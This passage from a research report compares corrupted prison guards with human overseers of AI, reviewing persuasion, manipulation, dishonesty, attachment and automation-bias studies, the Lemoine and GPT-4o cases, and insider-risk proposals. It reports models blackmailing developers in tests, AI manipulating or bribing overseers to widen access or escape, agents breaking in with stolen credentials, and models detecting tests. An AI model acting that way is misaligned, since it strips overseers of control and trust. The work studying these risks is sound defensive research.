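A harsh investigation can create a grievance or deepen one. The executive who hacked his former company blamed the humiliating way its security staff had treated him, though once caught he had a motive to blame someone else. Harshness also discourages other staff from coming forward. One officer told Frow-Jones that the prison's message to colleagues drifting into corruption was "we will have to punish you first", and that everyone knew who was under investigation. Staff who have watched an innocent colleague go through such an investigation may hesitate to report someone else or admit their own mistakes.

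Abrupt dismissal can also provoke an attack, but Shaw and Sellers's claim that dismissed employees committed over 80 per cent of infrastructure sabotage is poorly supported. They attribute the figure to a study cited earlier, apparently the unpublished 2010 manuscript, but their footnote cites an essay on why people commit espionage.

The study by Keeney and colleagues covers the right kind of incident and gives a much lower figure. Former employees or contractors committed 59 per cent of the 49 attacks, or about 29. Of those 29, 48 per cent had been fired, 38 per cent had resigned and 7 per cent had been laid off. Dismissed staff committed about 14 of the 49 attacks, or about 16 (a third) if we include layoffs. The higher figure may come from combining the wrong groups. FCW's *Revenge of the nerds* (2005), a trade-press article about the study, reported that 86 per cent of the former staff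 had been "fired or resigned". Somebody who overlooked the resignations and the current employees could easily turn this into "over 80 per cent dismissed", but there is no proof of this.

Even the corrected figure covers only sabotage, so it can't be used to estimate how many dismissed employees leave without harming anyone. The study's better lesson for managers is about timing. One company told a graphic artist who ran its website that it planned to suspend him for absenteeism. He still had remote access, and later that day he used it to delete information and deface the site. A prison takes the same risk if it tells an officer on Monday that it will suspend him on Friday and lets him keep his keys until then.

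## What experiments show about AI's influence on people

The guards described so far all came under pressure from other people. Researchers have no comparable collection of cases in which an AI system led its overseer to defect, so the best evidence comes from experiments, mostly on members of the public. In two role-plays in 2002, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded the people playing its gatekeepers to let it out, but he kept the conversations secret, so the role-plays are only of historical interest. Later experiments have tested whether AI can change people's opinions and actions, make them less honest, win their affection or make them less attentive.

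### Arguing with experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of persuasion so far. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants from an online survey site. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

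The human persuaders had every reason to try. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, received pay for about eight hours of research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The AI models still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
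|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. An overseer who receives a long, immediate explanation of why an alarm is false could also struggle to tell whether it is made up, though she may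 be able to check the logs.

An earlier and larger study also found that models persuade mainly by supplying information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people, and the leading models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. This small effect is surprising given the prison research, in which prisoners watch for officers who seem unhappy or afraid. But the models received details such as age, politics and initial opinion, which give far less leverage over someone than knowing about a secret debt.

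Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of it remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted its participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. This fading matters less for persuading a gatekeeper than for a political campaign, because a gatekeeper may have to decide quickly. OpenAI's teams have 30 minutes to decide whether a serious alarm is false, so an argument only has to convince them for that long.

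We can't infer from these figures how often an AI would convince such a team. The participants had no duty to resist, no colleague to consult and little to lose by changing their minds about a policy. They also had no history with the persuader, while an overseer may have worked with a model for months and know its habits. Studies that compare AI with human persuaders also have conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the conflict to context, and none of the contexts tested was a control room.

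### From opinions to actions

A gatekeeper's actions matter more than his opinions. In its last experiment, the 2026 team gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Participants who had talked to an AI gave about 21p more than the control group, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity gave about 7p more.

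In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

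If the same is true of overseers, the most worrying may be one who already thinks a safety rule is excessive. An AI would only have to get her to act on that belief. Asking for gradually larger commitments, which resembles the way prison favours can grow, raised signatures by 20.6 points. But all eight strategies in that experiment raised them by 16 to 24 points, so this one wasn't unusually effective.

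Neither study shows that ten minutes of conversation could make anyone take a risk like the one Harris took when he passed the parcel. He risked his career and his liberty, while people who signed a petition in one experiment gave up almost nothing and donors in the other could lose at most £1.

### Wrong answers and hidden goals

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on questions that, unlike those in the studies above, had correct answers. They gave 888 people a ten-question quiz and paid them for accuracy. Most of them chatted with a partner who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The partner was either the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding.

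Quiz takers chose a wrong answer 45.7 per cent of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4 per cent when a human did. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of their answers right, compared with 55.1 per cent on questions where Claude misled the quiz taker and 62.4 per cent where a human did. The quiz takers followed misleading advice to their own disadvantage, even after a warning that their partner might not be helpful.

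The quiz takers also learned as they went, and Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by about a point with each question, from about 13 points on the first to roughly four by the tenth. After a quiz taker had confidently seen through one of Claude's wrong answers, Claude's later success rate dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. Quiz takers who saw through a human went on trusting that person about as much as before.

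This is good news for overseers, who see far more than ten outputs from the same system. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave people plenty of chances to notice. An overseer would have much less warning if a model was right for months and misled her once. The result also depended on the model. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did no better overall than the human persuaders, although it was better at misleading people.

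Developers have begun to publish tests of manipulation, which means influencing people by bypassing their reasoning, for example with guilt or false urgency. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of its own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Before choosing, some read one-sided information cards, and the others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of pushing them towards one option. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative techniques and the other not to deceive anyone.

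In the conversations about policy, 30.3 per cent of the manipulative version's replies contained at least one manipulative technique, as did 8.8 per cent of the second version's, although nobody had asked it to use any. Yet the manipulative version was no better than the second at changing beliefs or behaviour there, and both did better than the cards on most measures. On food supplements, the manipulative version did reverse more people's preferences. A developer therefore can't judge how far a model will sway people just by counting its manipulative techniques. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure, so a test on one group of people may be a poor guide to how another group, such as a company's own safety staff, will respond.

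### Advice that encourages cheating

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested whether AI advice could make people dishonest, rather than just mistaken. They asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result for 50p per point, though only one in ten was actually paid. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who received no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some were already lying. Those who read AI-written advice encouraging them to lie reported 4.59, which more than doubled the average exaggeration.

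Advice written by humans had almost the same effect, with an average of 4.58, partly because the researchers had trained the AI, a small model called GPT-J, on the human advice. Advice to be honest made no difference, whether it came from a human or the AI. Telling people that the advice to cheat came from an AI didn't help either, and their average was then 4.61. Advice to cheat may work as a neutralisation, an excuse that in this case comes from someone else. Warning an overseer that a machine wrote the excuse might not make it less appealing.

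People may also cheat more when a machine can do it for them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes 13 later studies with more than 8,000 participants. When people reported their own die rolls, 95 per cent were honest. When they gave an AI exact rules for reporting the rolls, about 75 per cent were. When they only had to choose a goal for the AI, on a scale from accuracy to profit, 12 to 16 per cent were. The vaguer the instruction, the less people had to admit to themselves that they were cheating. An evaluator who would never write a false report might still ask an AI for a summary that won't delay the launch.

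A human assistant might object to a dishonest request. In one comparison, human agents carried out 42 per cent of the plainly dishonest instructions for the die task, while AI models carried out 93 per cent. The models were GPT-4 and others of its generation, and newer ones may refuse more often.

In all these studies, strangers cheated researchers out of small sums and nobody else suffered. The participants had no professional reputation to protect, and some may have treated the die roll as a game. The AI also had nothing to gain, whereas a prisoner who encourages an officer to cheat usually benefits from it.

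### Becoming attached to a chatbot

Officers can become attached to prisoners by talking to them every day, and many people now talk to an AI every day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers assigned personal topics to some participants and impersonal topics to others, and let the rest talk about anything.

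Emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot, was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day were more dependent at the end, even after the researchers controlled for their initial dependence. Among heavy users, people who discussed impersonal subjects, such as the history of technology, tended to become more dependent than those who could talk about anything. This matters for overseers because their conversations with AI are mostly about work and may last for hours.

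But the participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so loneliness or some other trouble could have caused both the long conversations and the dependence. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. A later study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), gives better evidence of cause because the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to control how relationship-seeking its behavior was. The relationship-seeking versions increased every measure of attachment. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week on average, and faster with those versions. Attachment was greatest when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking, so an overseer who watches for gushing affection may miss the behavior that creates the most attachment.

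People may also become attached to an AI without meaning to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people who happen to receive good emotional support from an AI come to prefer it to human support, and reports substantial shifts of this kind among users of an ordinary chatbot rather than a companion app. Harris told Doyle about his marriage because nobody else had asked, and a chatbot is available whenever an overseer wants to talk.

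These trials measured feelings and preferences. None tested whether participants would break a rule for the chatbot's sake, and someone can be sad when a conversation ends and still switch the system off. Most participants in the OpenAI trial spent only about five minutes a day with the chatbot, so it provides little evidence about people who work with a model all day.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

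Some users have protested the loss of a model they were attached to. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to "a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the protests were severe enough that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The protests continued under the slogan #keep4o when the company announced that it would end developers' access to the model in February 2026.

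Grief was only part of users' reaction to losing GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of a relationship with the model in 402 (27 per cent). Other users had built their work around GPT-4o or objected to losing a product they had paid for, and 93 posts combined attachment with practical dependence. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger analysis published in August, classified about 11 per cent of its posts as collective action and nearly 10 per cent as discussion of users' rights and AI governance. Losing a customised tool is a good reason to complain, but *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which changes to ChatGPT and to Replika, a companion chatbot, caused distress like that of a separation, not just disappointment.

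The posts come from people who cared enough to protest, so they can't show how common such attachment is among ChatGPT's users. The protesters were also customers rather than gatekeepers, free to campaign in public and with no duty to retire GPT-4o. But they got the company to temporarily reverse a decision about which model to keep running. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Staff who have to withdraw such a model may therefore face pressure from thousands of attached users, even if the staff aren't attached to it themselves.

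### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The best-known case of a tester who took a model's side dates from 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had been testing whether LaMDA, an unreleased language model, would produce hateful or discriminatory language. He also talked to it about religion, its rights and its stated fear of being switched off, and he came to believe that it was a person. He said he concluded this as a priest rather than as a scientist. He wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it.

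Lemoine began by dissenting openly. In April 2022 he sent Google executives a document arguing that LaMDA was sentient, and the company looked into his claims and rejected them. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee about what he considered Google's unethical conduct. In June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. He published a conversation with LaMDA and told his story to the press, and Google dismissed him in July.

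Unlike the participants in the experiments, Blake Lemoine was a professional with a duty, colleagues and a lot to lose. He understood that LaMDA was a language model but still concluded that it was sentient, a view most experts rejected. Nobody had bribed or threatened him. As with Ana Montes, a higher salary would hardly have changed his mind, because he thought he owed something to a party whose interests his employer was ignoring.

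Whether he defected is less clear. He knowingly broke a confidentiality rule, but he told his managers what he believed before he told anyone else, and he acted so publicly that Google could respond at once. He also didn't try to release LaMDA or falsify his test results. A tester who shared his beliefs but was skilled at secrecy would have been far more dangerous. We can't infer from one case how many testers come to feel as he did, and any count would miss those who keep quiet.

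### Approving without looking

An AI doesn't have to persuade or charm an overseer who has stopped checking its output. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked "automation bias". In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some students had a computerised aid, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who relied on instruments alone were less likely to miss it. Some students with the aid also followed its instructions when their instruments showed that it was wrong.

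Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that rate doesn't show how many approvals are careless. An experiment by Anthropic gives a better idea. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

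Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Boredom is the obvious explanation, though testers who got through that many prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

Users approve plans less readily than permission prompts, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for a whole task. Plans arrive less often than prompts and give users more to disagree with, and a user who rejects one may only want a small change. But the contrast suggests that the same people can pay attention when a decision seems worth making. Sixty-two per cent of users have at some point avoided the smaller decisions by turning off the prompts or telling Claude not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

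A user who routinely approves commands is much more like an officer who skips a night count than one who takes a bribe. An officer who takes a bribe knows he is helping somebody and has weighed what he gains against what he could lose. The officers who skipped the counts at Clinton didn't know about David Sweat's escape and had nothing to gain from it. They had learned from hundreds of quiet nights that nothing happens if they stay in their chairs. A user who has approved 50 harmless commands has likewise learned to expect the next one to be harmless. Higher pay or harsher penalties would do little to change the behavior of either, because neither is choosing to let anything through.

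Officers at Clinton logged rounds that nobody had made. Similarly, a click on "approve" records that a human reviewed a command, whether or not anyone read it. The officers' conduct was worse than a tired programmer's because they knew their entries were false.

Approving commands is in one way less forgiving than counting prisoners, because the Clinton officers had hundreds of chances to catch Sweat, while an approver has only one chance to stop a command that deletes a database. If five people reviewed the same command independently, and each caught it at the testers' average rate of 13.6 per cent, they would have about an even chance of stopping it (1 − 0.864⁵, or 52 per cent). They would do worse if each assumed that the others were reading carefully.

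Anthropic was testing a product it wanted people to use. The testers also had little reason to care, because they were working in an artificial environment on projects that weren't theirs, and nobody would have suffered if the command had run. Someone guarding her own company's data might check more carefully. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic checking. But users had chosen their own mode, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. Neither comparison covers the people who answer alarms at an AI company, who see fewer requests, have training and colleagues, and know that a real alarm could be serious.

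## Where the comparison between guards and AI overseers holds and where it fails

Suppose Harris works at an AI company instead of a prison. He uses a coding agent, reviews what it does and can stop it. His marriage is still failing, and he still wants to be liked. Some of the pressures that led him to pass the parcel would also exist in this job. Others would depend on something an AI workplace may not have, such as a person with cash to offer him.

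### Dependence on the system under guard

The comparison holds best for dependence. The guards Sykes studied gave way because they couldn't run a block without the prisoners' cooperation, and because their superiors judged them by how quiet the block was. Harris would feel the same pressure only if he needed the agent to get his work done and his managers cared more about his output than about his checking.

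The first condition already holds at OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days from agents for every day of human work. Before June, agents had contributed fewer working days than humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside developers pay. Researchers also asked one another for help less often. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with troublesome experiments, and one team stopped holding them. A researcher who lost access to agents might find that some of the human help the agents had replaced was no longer available.

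The second condition is harder to confirm. OpenAI tracks how much code its researchers write and how many experiments they run, but doesn't say that managers use these figures to assess anyone. Still, a careful review that finds nothing wrong raises neither figure, and a manager with a deadline will notice a late experiment sooner than an unread log.

Prisoners could punish a strict guard in Sykes's study by making his block unruly, whereas a coding agent will normally try something else when Harris rejects its command. Being strict therefore slows Harris down but doesn't lose him goodwill. His dependence on the agent is more likely to make him negligent than disloyal, though it would become disloyalty if he knew that something was wrong and let it through because his team needed the result by Friday.

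The comparison holds better for what Sykes called default, in which guards gradually hand over their work to prisoners. OpenAI found that researchers increasingly use agents to monitor training runs as well as to write code. Much of this monitoring is probably technical, such as noticing that a run has crashed. People also still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. But an overseer who asks one agent to check another and signs off on the result without reading it is in much the same position as the guard who let a prisoner check the cells.

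People who need AI don't always need one particular model. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model on security grounds in August, the computing power allocated to training and experiments with models of that class fell by a further 59.2 per cent in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. A prison officer can't exchange a difficult wing for an easier one so quickly. OpenAI was also able to impose the restriction and, earlier, to pause some of its training for two weeks, so dependence had not made stopping impossible.

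### Favours, leverage and money

A favour creates an obligation partly because the giver could have kept what he gave. The producers in the Munich experiments gave up a token, but an agent that repairs Harris's code gives up nothing and would do the same for anybody, so Harris may not feel indebted to it. This is only a guess, because those experiments tested human givers.

To have leverage over Harris, the agent would need to know about a breach he wants to hide and have some way to reveal it. He may well have committed one if he has approved hundreds of commands without reading them, and an agent with access to the company's email could reveal it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) is a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network. It notes that models have blackmailed their developers or users in research settings,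 but cautions that such tests don't show how models will behave once deployed.

But Doyle's hold over Harris came from knowing something that the prison didn't. At the AI company, Harris's manager could find the unread approvals in the logs, so the agent has less leverage over him. Harris may also be able to delete the memory of the agent, the only witness. That should worry his employer, because he could destroy evidence against himself.

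Bribery needs someone who can pay. Martin and Mercer (2025) expand their RUSI argument in *I'm Sorry Dave*, observing that debts and criminal associates have no direct equivalents in an AI system. This could change if companies let agents handle money. Said (2023) imagined such a case in *The El Chapo model of AI containment*, a blog post named after the Mexican drug lord who bribed his way out of prison. In it, an AI that manages a company's finances uses bribes or threats to win over a worker.

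The employer is a more ordinary source of money. An overseer who holds shares in her company may gain if a model is released on time. That gain would count as B in the bribery formula, but it would be legal, and nobody would have to approach her. Unlike a prison, which doesn't profit when contraband gets in, an AI company may profit, at least for a while, when an overseer ignores a warning.

### Attachment, grievance and silent colleagues

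Overseers could become attached to a system if they talked to it often enough, and the chatbot trials and Blake Lemoine's case suggest that some would. Martin and Mercer point out that current AI systems are not inherently social, because their survival doesn't depend on relationships as a human's does. This makes the agent different from Doyle, but it may not protect Harris, because his feelings depend on what he reads, whether or not it is sincere. He might find it harder to feel special, knowing that a hundred colleagues use the same model. Companies also replace models often, which can end an attachment early, though an attached overseer would be most tempted to interfere just before a replacement.

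An overseer can develop a grievance without any help from the AI. If the company passes Harris over for promotion, he can resent it as he resented the prison. The AI has no grudge of its own, but it can be a sympathetic listener. Martin and Mercer cite research showing that nearly all mainstream models tended to flatter and agree with their users. If Harris complains about his manager to such a model, it may supply him with a neutralisation.

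Commitment to a cause may matter more in AI companies than in prisons, because many people join these companies to influence a technology they expect to change the world. An overseer might put her country or open access to the technology above her duty. But a cause can also make her stricter, for example if she fears a careless release would kill people.

Colleagues have reasons to keep quiet in any workplace, and in an AI company they may also see fewer signs of misconduct. Reid could see Harris leaving Doyle's cell after a very short search, whereas a colleague at the next desk would see only someone typing. But an engineer who reports a colleague doesn't depend on him for physical safety, as a guard does. She mostly risks her career, and the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals suggests that some staff take that risk seriously.

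### One model and many overseers

Doyle could try to influence only the officers on one wing, and he had to remember what he had told each of them. A model can hold thousands of conversations at once without getting tired or impatient. Said noted in 2023 that El Chapo could speak to only a few people outside his prison, while anybody on the internet could start a conversation with an AI, which gave it "a much bigger pool for influence". However, separate copies of a model don't automatically share what they learn about people, so their conversations aren't necessarily coordinated.

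A model may also have access to a lot of information about each overseer. Doyle took months to learn that Harris's marriage was in trouble, but an agent that can search a company's email and calendars might find this in seconds. Martin and Mercer warn that someone could subvert an AI system to study patterns of activity inside an organisation and advise outsiders on how to manipulate its staff.

The number of overseers matters because one defector may be enough. If each of n overseers independently has a probability p of defecting in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

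1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody has measured p for AI overseers, so suppose it is 1 per cent. With 10 overseers, the chance that at least one defects is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. With 300, it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. More reliable staff would help, but even if p fell to 0.1 per cent, the chance with 300 overseers would still be about 26 per cent.

Now suppose that the 300 work in 150 fixed pairs and that both partners have to approve anything dangerous. A pair fails only if both defect, and the chance of that is 0.01², or one in 10,000. The chance that any of the 150 pairs fails is then about 1.5 per cent. If a defector could instead choose his own second approver, the company would be at risk whenever at least two of the 300 were willing to defect, and the chance of that is about 80 per cent. Two such people would normally struggle to find each other, but a model that talked to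 both could introduce them.

Overseers may not fail independently either. The same model can put the same argument to all of them, and a round of redundancies can embitter a whole department. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody would defect, but in the tenth each overseer has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. The average is still 1 per cent a year, but the results change considerably:

| Chance of at least one failure in a year, with 300 overseers | One approval needed | Two approvals needed, in fixed pairs |
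|---|---|---|
| Overseers fail independently | 95% | 1.5% |
| Failures cluster in one year in ten | 10% | 7.8% |

Defections cluster, so most years are safe, but a second approval loses most of its benefit because the conditions that lead one partner to defect will often lead the other to do the same.

The formula's accuracy depends on n, which should count only the people who could each let a given disaster happen alone. There may be a few dozen of them or none. Pistillo and colleagues report that GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, has over 1.3 million users, but most of them presumably guard nothing that one bad decision could release.

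### Records, resets and rehearsals

An AI company has some advantages over a prison. It can keep a complete record of what its overseers and models write to each other, while a prison can't record every word between an officer and a prisoner. Harris would have found it harder to drift into confiding in Doyle if he had known that a stranger might read a transcript of their conversations. Software can make the record without relying on the overseer's honesty, but the record does little good if nobody reads it.

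The company can also reset or replace a model in an afternoon, which removes any hold over an overseer that depended on the model's memory. But if the replacement is a fresh copy of the same model, it may respond to the same lonely overseer in the same way. Said also raised the problem that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy, alter and run the model.

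Developers can also test a model in advance. Martin and Mercer note that language models suit this because they can be tested endlessly and automated tests run quickly. A developer could present a model with a thousand invented overseers, some in debt and some recently divorced, and count how often it tried to exploit them. A prison can't test Doyle this way. The model's results might be too reassuring, though, if it recognised the test.

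Finally, overseers don't have to deal with an AI alone, because several people can watch the same exchange. OpenAI already sends its most serious alarms to three teams. This protection is weaker in everyday work, where one engineer may supervise several agents and nobody else reviews the work until the code is finished.

### AI as the insider

Martin and Mercer count an AI that betrays trust as an insider, and propose a single classification for human and AI insiders. It covers how deliberately they act, how far an outsider directs them, how well they hide, when they turned against the organisation, and how much access they have. But they accept that none of the usual checks on a job applicant would carry over directly to an AI.

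Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models in government agencies "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff, because both have authorised access and can do harm with it, whatever they intend. Since many official policies define an insider as a person, programmes based on them may not cover AI. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models adversarially in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past both.

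These are sensible proposals, but somebody has to read the monitoring reports and withdraw the model's access. Pistillo and colleagues mention cleared staff mainly as something a model can reach, alongside documents and networks. They want to adapt staff vetting for AI, but don't ask whether vetting should change for people who work with an AI all day. Martin and Mercer come closer to discussing the human guard in a passing example, where an AI persuades a manager to widen its access by claiming it can't do its job otherwise. Their category of outside influence would fit that manager well, with the AI as the outsider.

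The claim that the two risks are indistinguishable is also too strong to guide the choice of safeguards. An AI has no pension or liberty to lose, so a threat that deters Harris may not deter the AI.

Research on human oversight tends to focus on honest failure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for the oversight that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require, describes overseers who miss inaccurate outputs or fail to intervene effectively. Those overseers mean well and need better tools, but an overseer who deliberately lets a problem through might use better tools to hide what he had done.

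In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in their own work. They had drafted a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for a fictional robotics company that wanted a coding agent to write its product code. When they compared it with British government guidance on human insiders, they found that they had not considered the "potential malign influence of AI over human employees", including that an agent could make a malicious employee more skilled. They had not considered an agent that helps an outsider gain access either, partly because they had left deliberate misuse to a separate safety case. They had also recorded the objection that continued use of an agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, and judged that more evidence or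 better arguments could not remove it.

### Who would do the corrupting?

A sceptic may reply that today's models do not aim to corrupt anybody. Doyle wanted his parcel, but a coding agent may want nothing that Harris could give it. Barrett and colleagues used guidance that treats motivation, capability and opportunity as preconditions of harmful behaviour, and they accept that an agent without motivation may never scheme in practice. Martin and Mercer suggest that what looks like calculated deceit may be an unintended result of ambiguous instructions or patterns in training data. Even a model with harmful aims might not need a gatekeeper. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen login details, so they did not need anyone's consent.

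This objection is convincing against blackmail and bribery, which somebody has to plan, but much less so against dependence, fatigue and attachment, which can wear an overseer down without anyone intending it. A system trained to complete tasks may also keep pressing for approval because it can't finish a task without it.

People with motives to corrupt an overseer are easier to find. A state or a rival firm might want a company's secrets, and an ordinary user might want a restriction lifted. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, two Twitter employees gave Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government, and one, Abouammo, received payments from an official. A jury convicted him in August 2022. In March 2024 the Justice Department announced the arrest of a Google engineer named Ding. The indictment accused him of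 copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China. Both cases involved technology staff with access that outsiders could use, though neither concerned the oversight of AI.

A human corrupter also supplies much of what an AI lacks, including money, associates and a memory that the company can't erase. Martin and Mercer, in a RUSI commentary, expect the more sophisticated states and criminals to use their own AI systems to subvert other AI systems. These states and criminals could also use AI to choose which overseer to approach, and then make the offer themselves.

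### The arrest at OpenAI in October 2026

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The company dismissed him. According to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), prosecutors allege that he hid a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room he wasn't authorised to enter. They said a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture, but didn't say what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings.

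The two sides interpret much of the evidence differently. Prosecutors saw his family's one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia as part of a plan to flee. His lawyers replied that he had bought them more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for a paternity leave of about two months, and that he was close to becoming a US citizen. Prosecutors also said that a Saudi military official had booked his wife's flight out of the country after the arrest. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the lawyers described this man as her brother-in-law. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail, which troubled the judge.

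Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. On 24 November the judge, Alex Tse, agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors object that his lawyers have no basis for assuming the investigation is over. His trial is due to begin in January, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

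The case therefore doesn't show that a foreign state has corrupted anyone at an AI company. Even a conviction would reveal little about overseers, because Alfozan worked on OpenAI's products and the charge doesn't concern control of a model. According to The Jerusalem Post, investigators also say he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build an audio recorder. If they are right, a chatbot made an insider more capable without having any aim of its own.

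## Safeguards for human overseers and the evidence for them

Harris passed a parcel for a friend, Ana Montes spied out of conviction, and the officers at Clinton skipped their counts because nothing ever seemed to happen. No single safeguard would have stopped all of them. Vetting is meant to keep risky people out of the job, while searches and monitoring make employers more likely to catch those who defect. Rotation and shared decisions limit what one person can do alone. Support and early disclosure are meant to reach people before they have a serious secret to protect. Most of the evidence comes from prisons, defence agencies and laboratories, so applying it to people who oversee AI is partly guesswork.

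### Vetting

Vetting acts on predispositions, the first stage of the critical pathway. The US Defense Department asked its research centre PERSEREC whether to extend psychological screening to most or all applicants. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, reviewed the unclassified research and interviewed nine experts. They concluded that screening on that scale would be premature. All nine experts wanted the department to screen more applicants, but none wanted it to screen everyone.

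Baweja and colleagues found good evidence that traits such as narcissism and a tendency to anger are related to insider attacks. But much of that evidence comes from case studies of offenders, which can't show how strong the relationship is. Some of the relevant traits, including narcissism and introversion, are common, so a test based on them would flag many people who will never harm their employer.

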